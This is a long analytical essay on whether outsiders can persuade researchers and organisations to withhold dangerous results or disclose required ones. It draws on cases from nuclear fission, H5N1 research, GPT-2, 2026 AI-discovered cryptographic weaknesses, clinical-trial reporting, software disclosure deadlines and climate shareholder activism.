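For a dangerous result to stay secret, everyone who has it must agree to withhold it, whereas an employee who wants a finding made public needs to interest only one journalist or regulator. Suppose ten laboratories can each produce a dangerous result, and each has an independent 10% chance of deciding that publication is fine. The chance that all ten hold back is about 35%. If an outsider halves each laboratory's chance of publishing, the chance that all ten hold back rises to about 60%. But if one laboratory is determined to publish, the result will come out even if the outsider persuades the other nine.

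When several well-meaning people can each act alone, the one who most underestimates the harm tends to decide for everyone. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues apply the idea to AI companies in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*. They add that a company can publish a withheld result later but can't take it back once it's published, which is a reason to wait when in doubt.

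A researcher who withholds a result can lose the credit for it. If ten teams make the same discovery and only one publishes, that team gets the credit. An outsider who asks researchers not to publish therefore has to address their concern about credit as well as the danger of the result.

### Does publication help attackers or defenders more?

Withholding a result can also do harm, because defenders may need it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes the factors that determine whether publication helps attackers or defenders more.

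How much a publication helps attackers depends on whether they could use the knowledge and whether they would have got it anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from one another. Publication makes the most difference to people who are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it, a range that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". An original idea is most useful to experts who nearly had it themselves, while working code helps less skilled people and a trained model helps those who can't afford to train one. So a researcher can often publish the idea and withhold the code.

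The same two considerations apply to defenders. It also matters how many people would start working on a defence, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to put in place everywhere. The table shows the last two for several kinds of knowledge, mostly with examples from Shevlane and Dafoe.

| Knowledge | Is there a good defence? | How hard is it to spread? |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in software | Usually a patch, often within weeks | Easy, since many programs update themselves |
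| How to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key | Only giving up master keys | Hard, since someone has to change the locks in each building |
| How to make a new virus | Sometimes a vaccine, but there is still none for HIV | Slow, since people need doses |
| How to enrich uranium | Almost none against a nuclear bomb | Centrifuge designs don't help anyone build a better shelter |
| How to imitate a person's voice | Some detection, but it is costly and intrusive | Hard, since people would have to stop trusting familiar voices |

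In 2003 a computer security researcher published the master-key method, as was normal in his field, and locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. Each side was following a custom that made sense in its own field.

Shevlane and Dafoe think AI researchers made a similar mistake by borrowing arguments from computer security. Misuse of AI often exploits ordinary social habits, such as recognising a colleague by voice, which no software patch can fix. Defensive research can also help attackers. The team behind Grover, a model that writes fake news, found that when a detector filtered Grover's articles, the ones that got through were harder to detect. Anyone with a copy of the detector could therefore use it to pick out the most convincing fakes.

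"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" (2020) tentatively concludes that publishing AI research does more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases. But it counts only deliberate misuse and leaves out the other benefits of open science, so a finding that publication harms security on balance doesn't settle whether to publish. Some of AI's dangers have also become more like software vulnerabilities since 2020, because models now find flaws that a patch can fix.

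Researchers often argue that restraint is pointless because a rival will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude this argument and have researchers ask what decision they would like the whole field to make. Otherwise, everyone can justify publishing by saying that others will. This is good advice, but a researcher who withholds a result can still lose the credit for it to a rival who publishes.

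### Nuclear fission

In December 1938, chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis and was a guest at Columbia University, saw that the crucial next experiment would test whether each splitting atom released more than one neutron. If it did, those neutrons could split further atoms in a chain reaction, and someone might build a bomb.

On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, whose laboratory was likely to look for the neutrons. He warned of bombs, mentioned that physicists in America were discussing whether to hold back results, and promised to cable if they agreed on anything. Joliot waited for a cable but didn't get one. He and his colleagues Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski found the neutrons, and *Nature* published their paper on 18 March.

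Szilard's and Enrico Fermi's teams at Columbia had found them too. Fermi thought a bomb was a remote possibility and disliked secrecy, but he went along with Szilard. Both teams sent papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, and asked it to record the date and delay printing. On 31 March the physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled the French, proposing that everyone do the same. Journals would log the papers, and friendly laboratories would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists were willing.

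The French refused, replying that the proposal was reasonable but too late because the American press had already reported related work from a laboratory in Washington. That was a fair complaint, and they couldn't know whether every American laboratory would keep to the deal. They also wanted to publish because they were ahead in a race and needed money for the next experiments, and because Joliot believed in open science. On 22 April, *Nature* published their estimate that each fission released about 3.5 neutrons, which was too high but made a chain reaction look likely. Within about a week, physicists in Hamburg and Göttingen had alerted the German authorities to the potential of nuclear energy. By then Columbia had released its own papers, since there was little point in withholding them any longer.

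Szilard needed only a handful of laboratories to agree, and he failed because Joliot's did not. The historian Spencer Weart told the story in *Scientists with a Secret* (1976), and much of it involves small failures of communication. If Szilard had sent a cable in February, Joliot might at least have discussed the idea before he had a paper to withhold.

The French group changed its mind because of the war. On 30 October 1939 it deposited a sealed note on chain reactions with the Academy of Sciences in Paris, which recorded the date and kept the contents secret.

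In 1940 Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded the National Research Council, which advised the American government on science, to set up a committee to review sensitive papers. Journal editors sent it manuscripts on uranium. If the committee thought a paper dangerous, it asked the author to wait, and the journal held the paper and recorded the date it had arrived. The system was voluntary, and it started slightly too late. In June 1940 the *Physical Review* printed the discovery of neptunium, an important step towards plutonium, and British physicists protested.

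After that, secrecy mostly held. In May 1940, Louis Turner of Princeton wrote a paper on getting atomic energy from the common form of uranium, in effect a case for using plutonium. In January 1941, Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues reported making plutonium. The *Physical Review* did not publish either paper until 1946, but it included their original dates, so the physicists kept credit for being first.

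Several things helped Breit succeed where Szilard had failed. Germany had conquered much of Europe by the summer of 1940, so physicists needed less convincing of the danger. Joliot's laboratory was under occupation and no longer a rival. Breit could also work through a few journal editors, who could stop a paper whatever its author thought, while Szilard had to win over each laboratory. Recording the date of each withheld paper removed much of the reward for publishing anyway. These factors came together, so it's hard to say which mattered most. Voluntary restraint also didn't have to last long, because the government soon took over the research and classified it.

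Secrecy may have had a large effect on the German bomb project. In 1940 Szilard pressed Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. German physicists tested graphite that was evidently impure, got a discouraging result and relied instead on very scarce heavy water. Historians disagree about how much this delayed the project, and cost also influenced the choice of heavy water.

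But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on fission had disappeared from American journals. He concluded from their absence that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two research teams with American government funding altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of people with confirmed infections, but it hardly ever passed from person to person. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam sent its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin sent its paper to *Nature*.

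That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a group of experts who advise the US government, recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. The government agreed and asked the authors and editors to follow the recommendation.

Nobody involved had clear authority to decide. The board could only advise. The government had funded the research, but it was unclassified, and one of the laboratories was abroad. The editors were free to print what they liked. They were willing to consider cuts, but *Science* insisted on a plan for giving the full details to scientists who needed them, such as those watching for dangerous strains in poultry.

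Nobody produced a workable plan for giving the details only to selected scientists. Someone would have had to decide which scientists qualified, in dozens of countries, and then stop them from passing the details on. In February 2012, experts at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay, partly because they thought selective access was impractical.

In March the board reviewed revised versions of both papers and reversed itself, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The revisions made it clearer that Fouchier's virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air, so some of the alarm had rested on a misunderstanding. The board also heard that knowing the mutations would help with surveillance. One member, Michael Osterholm, complained afterwards that the government had arranged the meeting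 to get this result.

The Dutch government used the strongest legal power in the affair when it told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his paper to *Science*. He applied under protest and got the licence in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

The board delayed publication by several months but won no lasting cuts. Outsiders had more success with the research itself. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in work on making the virus more transmissible, which they extended to about a year. They were responding to the public controversy, and they may have found a pause easier to accept because nobody would fall behind if they all stopped together. The pause needed only a few dozen people to wait, without the system for sharing secrets that withholding the papers would have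 required.

### Connor Leahy and GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually convincing text, but released only a small version because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and fake reviews. It planned a staged release of larger versions over several months so that people could study the harms in between.

Academics who work on language responded mostly negatively when OpenAI withheld GPT-2, according to Howard (2019) in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*. Some said the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it for publicity.

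Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, set out to copy the full model using free computing time from Google. In June he announced that he would release his copy on 1 July. He argued that others could easily build one anyway, and that people would learn to distrust machine-written text sooner if they could see it.

People at OpenAI and elsewhere then contacted him. In his essay *The Hacker Learns to Trust* (2019), which Ben Pace shared on the forum LessWrong with background and commentary, Leahy wrote that the conversations had weakened his confidence in some of his arguments and that he would not release the model. He was persuaded mainly by an argument about precedent, and did not conclude that GPT-2 was very dangerous. The argument was that someone would eventually build a model that really was dangerous, and by then researchers would need an established habit of respecting one another's safety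 concerns. If they mocked or undercut anyone who delayed a release, nobody would dare to delay when it mattered.

Of these cases, Leahy's is the best evidence that personal persuasion changed a decision. He had announced a plan with a date, but he dropped it after outsiders talked to him and gave their arguments as the reason. Public criticism may have helped, but going ahead would have made things easier for him with many researchers.

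But he gave up less than it sounds. His own tests had shown that his copy was clearly weaker than OpenAI's model. He was also a student working alone, with no employer or investors expecting a product. And he probably got more attention for holding back than he would have got for releasing a mediocre copy.

His restraint didn't keep the model out of circulation for long. In August OpenAI released a version about half the size of the full one and reported that coordination was "difficult, but possible". It noted that several organisations could train a model as large as the full GPT-2, but that nobody had released one. Within days, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues published a copy of the full-size model in *OpenGPT-2*. Shevlane and Dafoe interviewed Aaron Gokaslan, one of the two master's students at Brown University who led this work. The students wanted to show that replication was easy and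 that partial publication was therefore futile. Gokaslan also objected that OpenAI's delay was much longer than the usual delay in disclosing software flaws.

In November OpenAI released the full model. It acknowledged that others had released larger ones since August, but said it had kept to its original plan so that researchers would have a complete example of a staged release. It also said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Judging by the evidence from 2019, the people who thought GPT-2 was fairly harmless were right, and Leahy's decision prevented little or no damage and was useful mainly as a rehearsal.

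A conversation can change someone's mind about one release without settling what they will do about the next. In 2020, Leahy helped found EleutherAI, a volunteer group that set out to build open versions of GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor, and released several models. He and his colleagues argued, among other things, that safety researchers needed large models to study. He later became a prominent campaigner against the race to build more powerful AI.

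### Turning persuasion into routine

Leahy had announced his plan in advance, which gave people time to talk to him. Most researchers don't announce theirs, so several groups have tried to make such conversations a routine part of publishing.

The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies, universities and campaign groups, published six recommendations in *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021). It asked researchers to report the possible harms of their work and to make it normal to discuss them. It asked lab leaders to review those harms early in a project and to praise researchers who point them out. It asked conferences and journals to consider harms in peer review and to set up a separate process for risky papers.

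Reviewing early is probably the best of these ideas. By the time a paper is ready, its authors may have spent a year on it and told colleagues about the result, so they give up far more by withholding it than they would have by choosing a different experiment. Joliot's group already had this problem when Weisskopf's cable arrived.

There is little evidence that people have adopted the recommendations in the Partnership's 2021 report. The NeurIPS conference began asking authors to discuss the broader effects of their work in 2020, so the report can't have caused that change. NeurIPS made the requirement part of its checklist in 2021, and it also sends some papers to ethics reviewers. These measures have changed routines, but mainly by making authors write about harm, and it's hard to find a case in which they led someone to withhold a dangerous result.

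Wasil and colleagues recommended that each AI company set up a review board with members from its safety and security teams, and have researchers fill in a questionnaire about catastrophic risks before publishing. They also proposed storing sensitive findings in private repositories that record the date. The *Physical Review* did something similar with Turner's and Seaborg's papers. This would protect only a researcher's claim to priority, and a company that wants to sell a product gains little from proving years later that it had the idea first.

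The big companies now withhold much more than they did in 2019. OpenAI offered GPT-3 through a service it controlled instead of releasing the model, and Wasil and colleagues cite Anthropic's statement that it rarely publishes work on making models more capable. Both companies gave safety reasons, but secrecy also protected their business. Safety arguments may have succeeded here largely because withholding was profitable, and companies that profit from releasing their models openly have kept doing so.

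### The cryptography findings of 2026

The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December are a much more serious case than GPT-2, because they affect cryptography that people rely on now. The companies withheld their methods, the names of the algorithms, and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said they had also restricted access to the findings and tightened the security of their strongest models.

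The only outsiders known to have influenced what the companies disclosed were the US government officials they consulted. No public evidence shows that these officials had to persuade the companies to withhold the methods. Both companies reported the weaknesses themselves, and publishing a way to attack the internet would have been disastrous for their reputations and probably for their customers. Most likely they would have kept the methods secret anyway, and the government mainly affected the timing and wording of the announcement.

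Anthropic's earlier choices suggest that it publishes attacks that don't threaten working systems and withholds those that might, regardless of who asks. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two new attacks, one on a proposed digital signature scheme and one on a weakened version of a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use. In November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, a leading type of cryptography designed to resist future quantum computers. That attack was far from practical.

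Officials have reportedly asked AI companies to pause research, which goes further than withholding results. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays a New York Times report that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, asked both companies to stop their cryptography research, with any further work going to a small team that coordinated with the agency. VandeHei (2026) also reports a request to pause in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* and traces the private talks back to the summer, but couldn't establish whether every company had complied. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Reuters report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all paused work. The NSA disputes that it asked for a pause.

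If the reports are right, the companies halted a line of research at officials' request, which campaigners have never persuaded them to do. The request came privately from an agency with unusual expertise and considerable power over the companies, so it is a poor model for other outsiders. VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, so the companies had reason to take a request seriously even without a law behind it.

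On Shevlane and Dafoe's account, withholding the methods makes sense for now. The new post-quantum standards provide a defence because they rely on different mathematics that doesn't share the weaknesses. But adopting them is slow, more like replacing locks than installing a software update. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish switching their systems in the first half of 2027, and many other organisations have less money and expertise. Until those organisations switch, the methods would help attackers more than defenders, who can act on the warning without knowing how the attack works.

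Announcing that the weaknesses exist is also risky, because other researchers then know there is something to find. The companies may have kept their discovery dates secret for a similar reason, since others could use the dates to guess how hard the work was. But millions of organisations were unlikely to hurry to replace their cryptography without some explanation.

### The case against secrecy

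Secrecy can leave mistakes uncorrected. Anthropic showed its lattice results to several outside cryptographers on 16 November, two weeks before publishing them. On the day of publication, some of them formally responded as a new body, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). They explained that the attack would need vastly more computation against the current standards than known attacks, and advised organisations to keep adopting those standards. Without that assessment, a correct theorem could have led people to avoid the safer system.

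Independent cryptographers can't do the same for the findings that Anthropic and OpenAI withheld. Constantin quotes Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, as confirming that the discovery is new and valid. This is good evidence that the weaknesses are real, though his agency learned of them from the NSA. But outsiders can learn little from it about how much an attack would cost, which a bank needs to know to decide how urgently to act. Anthropic and OpenAI could help by letting a few cryptographers from outside government examine the methods in confidence and publish an estimate of the danger. The review group also wants AI companies to share what they tried, which systems withstood the attacks and how much effort they spent. These results would help defenders choose what to switch to.

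Partial secrecy can also cause panic. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When*, notes that rumours grew when the review group's website appeared, promising a statement. People took a body set up to give calm advice as a sign of catastrophe. Flyorov had drawn a similar inference from the gap in American journals, but his was correct. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, describe a week of apparently conflicting warnings in which even security experts struggled to judge the threat and cryptocurrencies plunged. An American official eventually assured the public that nobody needed to hoard food.

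Critics also object that secrecy favours whoever already has the secret. The NSA is considering rules that would require security clearances for some AI research on cryptography and let the agency see findings first, according to the Reuters report. The NSA protects American systems but also breaks into foreign ones, so it would sometimes have a reason to leave a weakness unfixed.

Grubbs (2026) makes this argument on behalf of academic cryptographers in *Un cri de cœur chiffré*. He accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate but fears that the restrictions could stifle independent research, something he says the NSA has wanted to do at various points for half a century. He expects large companies to negotiate exceptions while start-ups and universities get none. He also thinks badly designed limits would slow the engineers who have to replace the vulnerable systems.

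Grubbs reports that Anthropic now forbids customers to use Claude to find new ways of breaking widely used cryptography, even if they belong to its programme for verified security professionals. Anthropic expects the safeguards to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus models, but concedes that they may block some legitimate work, including the design of new cryptography and related mathematics. They could still affect a large share of the sessions that cryptographers need. Grubbs has an interest in the matter as an academic in the field, but his colleagues are already reporting refusals for work that the same models helped with a few weeks earlier.

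In 1940, a physicist who hadn't seen Turner's paper could still have had the same idea. A company that controls a leading research tool can do more than withhold a result. It can also make the result harder for its customers to rediscover, though it can't stop people who use other tools.

Those other tools limit what secrecy can achieve. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses separately within months of each other, and VandeHei reports that Google had made some progress too. If several American companies can find such weaknesses, a laboratory elsewhere probably can before long, and both companies pointed out that American laboratories are not the only ones. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure of discoveries that threaten systems in use, but opposes slowing the research itself, because adversaries will continue regardless.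 Goldwasser won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the foundations of cryptography. She also co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but that doesn't weaken her argument that adversaries will continue.

Her distinction between publishing and researching is useful but hard to maintain. To stay ahead, defenders need someone to keep looking for weaknesses, and every new one is another secret that someone could steal. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear China could take the work from the companies, which are largely responsible for their own security.

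Others are likely to rediscover a withheld result, so outsiders have reason to ask for a delay rather than permanent secrecy. They could ask researchers to withhold a method until a stated event, such as the replacement of most vulnerable systems, and to deposit a dated copy with someone trustworthy in the meantime. Researchers give up less if they know when they can publish and that they will still get the credit, and others can eventually check the work. Anthropic and OpenAI haven't given a date or a condition for publishing theirs.

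## What do experiments and long records in other fields show?

The evidence from AI comes from a small number of companies, which were usually under several kinds of pressure at once. In some other fields, outsiders have asked hundreds of organisations for the same information over many years. In a few studies, researchers chose at random whom to ask, which is the most reliable way to tell whether asking made the difference.

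Medicine has one of the longest records. A company or university that tests a treatment on people may publish a success and leave a failure unpublished, and doctors who read only about the successes will overrate the treatment. American law therefore requires the organisers of many trials to post a summary of the results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register, within a year of finishing. But the FDA (2026), the US medicines regulator, found no posted results for 29.6% of the studies that very probably fell under the rule.

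### Email reminders

Sending a reminder is the mildest step an outsider can take. Maruani and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of sending email reminders of the legal requirement for posting results*, tested this on 379 clinical trials that appeared to have missed the legal deadline for posting results. A computer picked 190 of them at random, and one of the researchers emailed the person responsible for each. The email looked like a survey asking why the results weren't on the register, which Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Results Reporting Improved with Email Reminders* (2014) calls a "cover" for the reminder. The email also mentioned the possible penalties. The people responsible for the other 189 trials got no email.

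After three months, 19% of the trials in the email group had results on the register, compared with 13% of the others. This was the study's main test, and the difference was small enough to be due to chance. After six months the figures were 24% and 14%, a difference that chance would rarely produce.

The researchers also found that they had included 48 trials by mistake. Without those trials, their figures work out to 20 of 164 (12%) in the email group with results after six months, and 5 of 167 (3%) in the other group. With or without them, the researchers got about one extra set of results for every ten or eleven emails. That is worthwhile for a few minutes' work, but most recipients still posted nothing. The study was also too short to show whether the emails produced results that would otherwise have stayed hidden, or just hurried people who would have posted them a year later.

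Reminders had a similar effect in Germany. *Improving research transparency with individualized report cards* cites a 2023 study of researchers who had started to register a trial but hadn't finished. Five weeks after a reminder email, 11% of the registrations were complete, compared with 4% among researchers who got no email.

Maruani's otherwise friendly emails mentioned penalties, but the FDA rarely threatens anyone with a fine. The campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM) counted only five formal notices that did so, though it says these usually got the results posted. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that the FDA sent two more in October 2026, to Duchesnay and Addex.

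In March 2026 the FDA tried reminders on a much larger scale, writing to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. An agency could measure the effect of such a mailing at almost no cost by delaying a random tenth of the letters for six months.

### Badges for sharing data

Some journals reward openness with a badge, a small symbol printed on the article. Once a paper is accepted, its authors can apply for one by putting their data in an open repository. *Psychological Science*, a leading psychology journal, introduced badges in January 2014. *Badges to Acknowledge Open Practices* (Kidwell et al., 2016) found that the share of the journal's articles reporting open data rose from 1.5% in the first half of 2012 to 39.4% in the first half of 2015.

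This is a large increase for such a small reward, but the badges probably didn't cause all of it. The journal made four other changes in 2014, according to a critic cited in *Badges for sharing data and code at Biostatistics*. Researchers who already liked to share data may also have started sending their papers to the journal because it offered badges, in which case the badges attracted open researchers without making anyone more open. Transparency rankings have the same problem when companies can choose whether to take part.

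A later experiment removed both problems by choosing at random who could get a badge. *Did awarding badges increase data sharing in BMJ Open?* took 160 articles in a medical journal and offered a badge for half of them. Only two articles in each group ended up with shared data, so the estimate is very imprecise. The badge could have done anything from cutting the odds of sharing by 90% to multiplying them by nine. But there was no increase on the scale seen at *Psychological Science*.

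The researchers suggest that medical data are harder to share because they contain private information about patients, who may not have agreed to sharing. A badge can persuade someone who was nearly willing to share anyway, but it won't make up for the weeks spent removing patients' details or getting their consent. In another study that wasn't randomised, badges at the statistics journal *Biostatistics* came with a modest rise in data sharing and no detectable change in code sharing.

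### British universities and the letters from Parliament

European rules also require organisers to post the results of drug trials within a year of completion. *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register* (Goldacre and colleagues, 2018) found that about half of the trials due to report had done so. Universities did especially badly. The researchers also launched the EU Trials Tracker, a website that names each organisation and shows how many of its results are overdue.

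Campaigners used such figures to interest politicians. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee held an inquiry in 2018, and in January 2019 its chair wrote to more than fifty universities and other public bodies, asking them to post all their missing results by the summer. The committee couldn't fine anyone, but he warned that it would hold a public hearing after the deadline and invite the worst offenders to explain themselves.

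*Improving clinical trial transparency at UK universities* (Keestra, Rodgers and colleagues, 2022) followed 20 of the largest universities. The first row of the table gives the study's main result, and the second combines the trials from all 20.

| | October 2018 | June 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of due trials with results, per university | 29% | 91% |
| All 20 universities' due trials with results | 119 of 232 (51%) | 737 of 796 (93%) |

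The average for 2018 looks worse than the total because it gives a university with one overdue trial as much weight as a university with sixty. But the total probably makes 2018 look too good, because the tracker counts a trial only if the university has marked it as completed. The number of due trials more than tripled in under three years, partly because more trials had finished, but probably also because universities had corrected old entries that should have counted from the start. By either measure, the universities posted more than 600 additional sets of results.

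The letters are a likely cause, because they contained a precise demand with a deadline and the universities complied. Another study looked at 26 large research institutions across Europe, under the same European rules, and found a reporting rate of only 28%. *Trends and variation in data quality and availability on the European Union* compared countries, using trials that were each overseen by a single national regulator. Britain had results for 53.8% of its trials, while every other country with a similar amount of research was below 40%. Neither comparison is randomised, and Britain also had the most active campaigners. One of Keestra's co-authors, Till Bruckner, runs TranspariMED, a campaign group that had pressed for the inquiry.

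The universities' other trials suggest that they hadn't become more open in general. The letters covered only drug trials on the European register. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* examined the trials British universities had registered on the American one. In October 2020 they had posted results there for only about 10% of the trials whose results were due, leaving 1,468 without any. American law required results from just four of those. The universities had done little beyond what both a parliamentary committee and the law called for.

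The universities' written policies improved less than their reporting. Keestra and colleagues scored each policy out of seven, and the average rose from 2.8 to 4.6. Six of the 20 universities met the full standard in 2020. Some may have cleared a backlog to avoid an embarrassing hearing without making sure it wouldn't build up again. But the scores don't include changes made outside the written policy. Imperial College London, for example, kept the same policy but began running workshops and sending its researchers reminders.

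A tracker seems to achieve much less when the people using it have no authority. The Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?* names and ranks organisations that report results late in the United States, and calculates the fines the government could have imposed. UAEM used its data to contact 39 organisations with poor records. According to UAEM's *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* (2026), compliance rose by an average of 2.17% between December 2025 and March 2026, and some of the 39 got worse. The period was short and there was no comparison group, so even that small rise might have happened anyway.

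Legal duties to report results seem to increase reporting even when nobody enforces them. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* found results on the American register for 46% of the universities' trials, while an earlier study found them for 77% of trials that were legally required to report them. The two groups differ in other ways, so the law may not explain the whole gap.

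Campaigners have recently had another success in Europe. In May 2026 TranspariMED publicised a study showing that half of European drug trials were breaking a new transparency law. Twenty health groups wrote to the European Medicines Agency in June, and in July the agency announced a series of measures. According to *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting* (Bruckner, 2026), the agency now sends automatic reminders and publishes regular figures, which show that fewer than 10% of due trials are missing results. The 50% and 10% figures can't be compared directly, because a result that arrives late breaks the law but is no longer missing, and because the agency knows about deadline extensions that outsiders can't see. Bruckner also notes that regulators don't seem to check what is in the documents, some of which lack basic results.

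### Deadlines for fixing software

Someone who finds a security flaw in a company's software could publish it at once, which would warn users but also help attackers. Telling only the company is safer at first, but the company may take years to fix the flaw or never fix it. Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the finder tells the company privately, gives it a deadline, and then publishes the details whether or not the company has acted.

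Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives companies 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. Under its *90+30 policy*, if a company releases a fix in that time, the team waits another 30 days so that users can install it. A company that needs slightly longer can get up to 14 extra days, but only if it commits to finishing within them (Google Project Zero, 2019).

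| Company releases a fix | Project Zero publishes the details |
|---|---|
| Day 47 | Day 77 |
| Day 83 | Day 113 |
| Day 100, with an agreed extension | Day 120 at the latest |
| Not by day 90, and no extension | Day 90 |

The company knows from the start that it can't prevent publication by arguing, stalling or ignoring the emails. When Project Zero revised its policy in 2020, it reported that companies were fixing 97.7% of the flaws within the deadline (Security Magazine's *Google Announces Project Zero's Full 90 Day Disclosure Policy*). That figure doesn't show how many they would have fixed in 90 days without a deadline. Google's power also makes its reports hard to ignore, so a lone student who sets the same deadline may get a slower response.

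In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) tried to measure the effect of publication itself on how quickly companies fix software flaws. They combined records from CERT/CC, an American centre that passes reports of flaws to software companies, and SecurityFocus, a website that published them. They estimated that a company was 137% more likely to release a fix once the flaw was public, and that immediate publication brought the fix forward by almost 29 days. Companies also fixed severe flaws faster. They were slower when CERT/CC hadn't handled the report, perhaps because the centre had good contacts and explained the flaws well.

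Nobody assigned flaws to publication at random, so Arora's estimate depends on how well the analysis adjusts for differences between the flaws. The blog Shape of Code (2016) plotted the same data, which cover 2001 to 2003, and questioned the popular belief that publication speeds up fixes. A simple plot could mislead, because people may be more likely to publish a flaw when the company is already slow to fix it, which would make publication look useless even if it helped. But researchers can't be sure they have corrected for every such difference.

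Publishing a flaw can speed up the fix and still leave users worse off, because attackers may use the flaw before the fix arrives. This is the main argument for keeping a flaw private for a time before publishing it.

In July 2025, Project Zero began a trial policy of disclosing some information much earlier, within about a week of reporting a flaw (Willis, 2025). It now names the company and the product and gives the date of the report and the deadline, but publishes no technical details at that point. Big Sleep, a joint project with Google DeepMind, adopted the same policy. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists the open cases. For example, the team reported several flaws to Apple on 30 October 2026, and Apple has until 28 January 2027 to fix them.

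Disclosure theory suggests why this might work, since a company finds it harder to stay silent once people know it has something to tell. Customers can now ask Apple about a particular report, and everyone can see when the deadline passes. The change also gives attackers a hint about where to look, though not a very useful one when the product is as large as "macOS Frameworks". The security expert Bruce Schneier had mixed feelings about the change (Schneier, 2025, *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*).

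### Shareholders and climate risk

In the United States, even investors who hold only a few shares in a company can submit a proposal for all the shareholders to vote on, and many have used this to ask companies about climate change. Reid and Toffel (2009), in *Responding to public and private politics*, found that such proposals made large American companies more likely to disclose information about their emissions and climate strategies. Other companies in the same industry also became more likely to disclose. Threats of regulation had a similar effect, both on the companies threatened and on others in their industry.

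But activists may target companies that seem ready to give in, and then get credit for disclosures that were coming anyway. Flammer, Toffel and Viswanathan (2021) dealt with this better in *Shareholder activism and firms' voluntary disclosure of climate change risks*. They followed 265 large American companies from 2010 to 2016. Each year CDP, a nonprofit that collects environmental information, asked companies about three kinds of climate risk: new regulations, physical damage such as flooding, and anything else, such as changing customer demand. The researchers counted how many of the three each company disclosed.

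Companies disclosed an average of 2.2 kinds of risk. In the year after a shareholder submitted an environmental proposal, a company's number rose by about 0.1, or 4.6%, which is about one more kind of risk disclosed for every ten proposals. This estimate allows for general trends, the company's usual level of disclosure and its finances.

The researchers then looked at waves of activism, in which one shareholder sent the same proposal to at least five companies in a season. Such a shareholder is less likely to have chosen any particular company because it was about to disclose more. The estimated effect was about 0.35, more than three times as large as the earlier estimate, though less precise. This makes it unlikely that targeting explains the whole result. The evidence is still weaker than random assignment would provide, because the investor decides which companies get the proposal.

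Proposals from long-term institutional investors seemed to work best, with an effect of about 0.15, while those from short-term investors had roughly no effect. But these differences could easily be due to chance, so activists shouldn't rely on them much.

Most of the shareholder proposals lost the vote, but companies responded anyway. One that passed, in 2017, asked ExxonMobil to report on climate risk. The company opposed it, but 63% of shareholders supported it, and ExxonMobil later agreed to report. Investors seem to like the information, since share prices rose by about 1% more than expected in the three weeks around a disclosure that followed a proposal.

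The study's main weakness is that it counts kinds of risk and doesn't judge what companies wrote about them. A company could raise its score by adding a vague paragraph on flooding. Flammer thinks a legal requirement would probably do more for the amount and quality of disclosure, and suggests that long-term investors press for both.

Some evidence also suggests that companies respond differently to different kinds of pressure. *Organizational Responses to Public and Private Politics* examined American oil and gas companies from 1982 to 2010. The companies tended to change their internal practices when climate activists testified in Congress, but mostly changed how they presented themselves to the public when activists protested against them directly.

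### How much of this applies to AI?

Outsiders in these fields were most successful when everyone knew exactly what was missing, anyone could see that it was missing, and the organisation could easily supply it. Some requests to AI companies meet these conditions much better than others.

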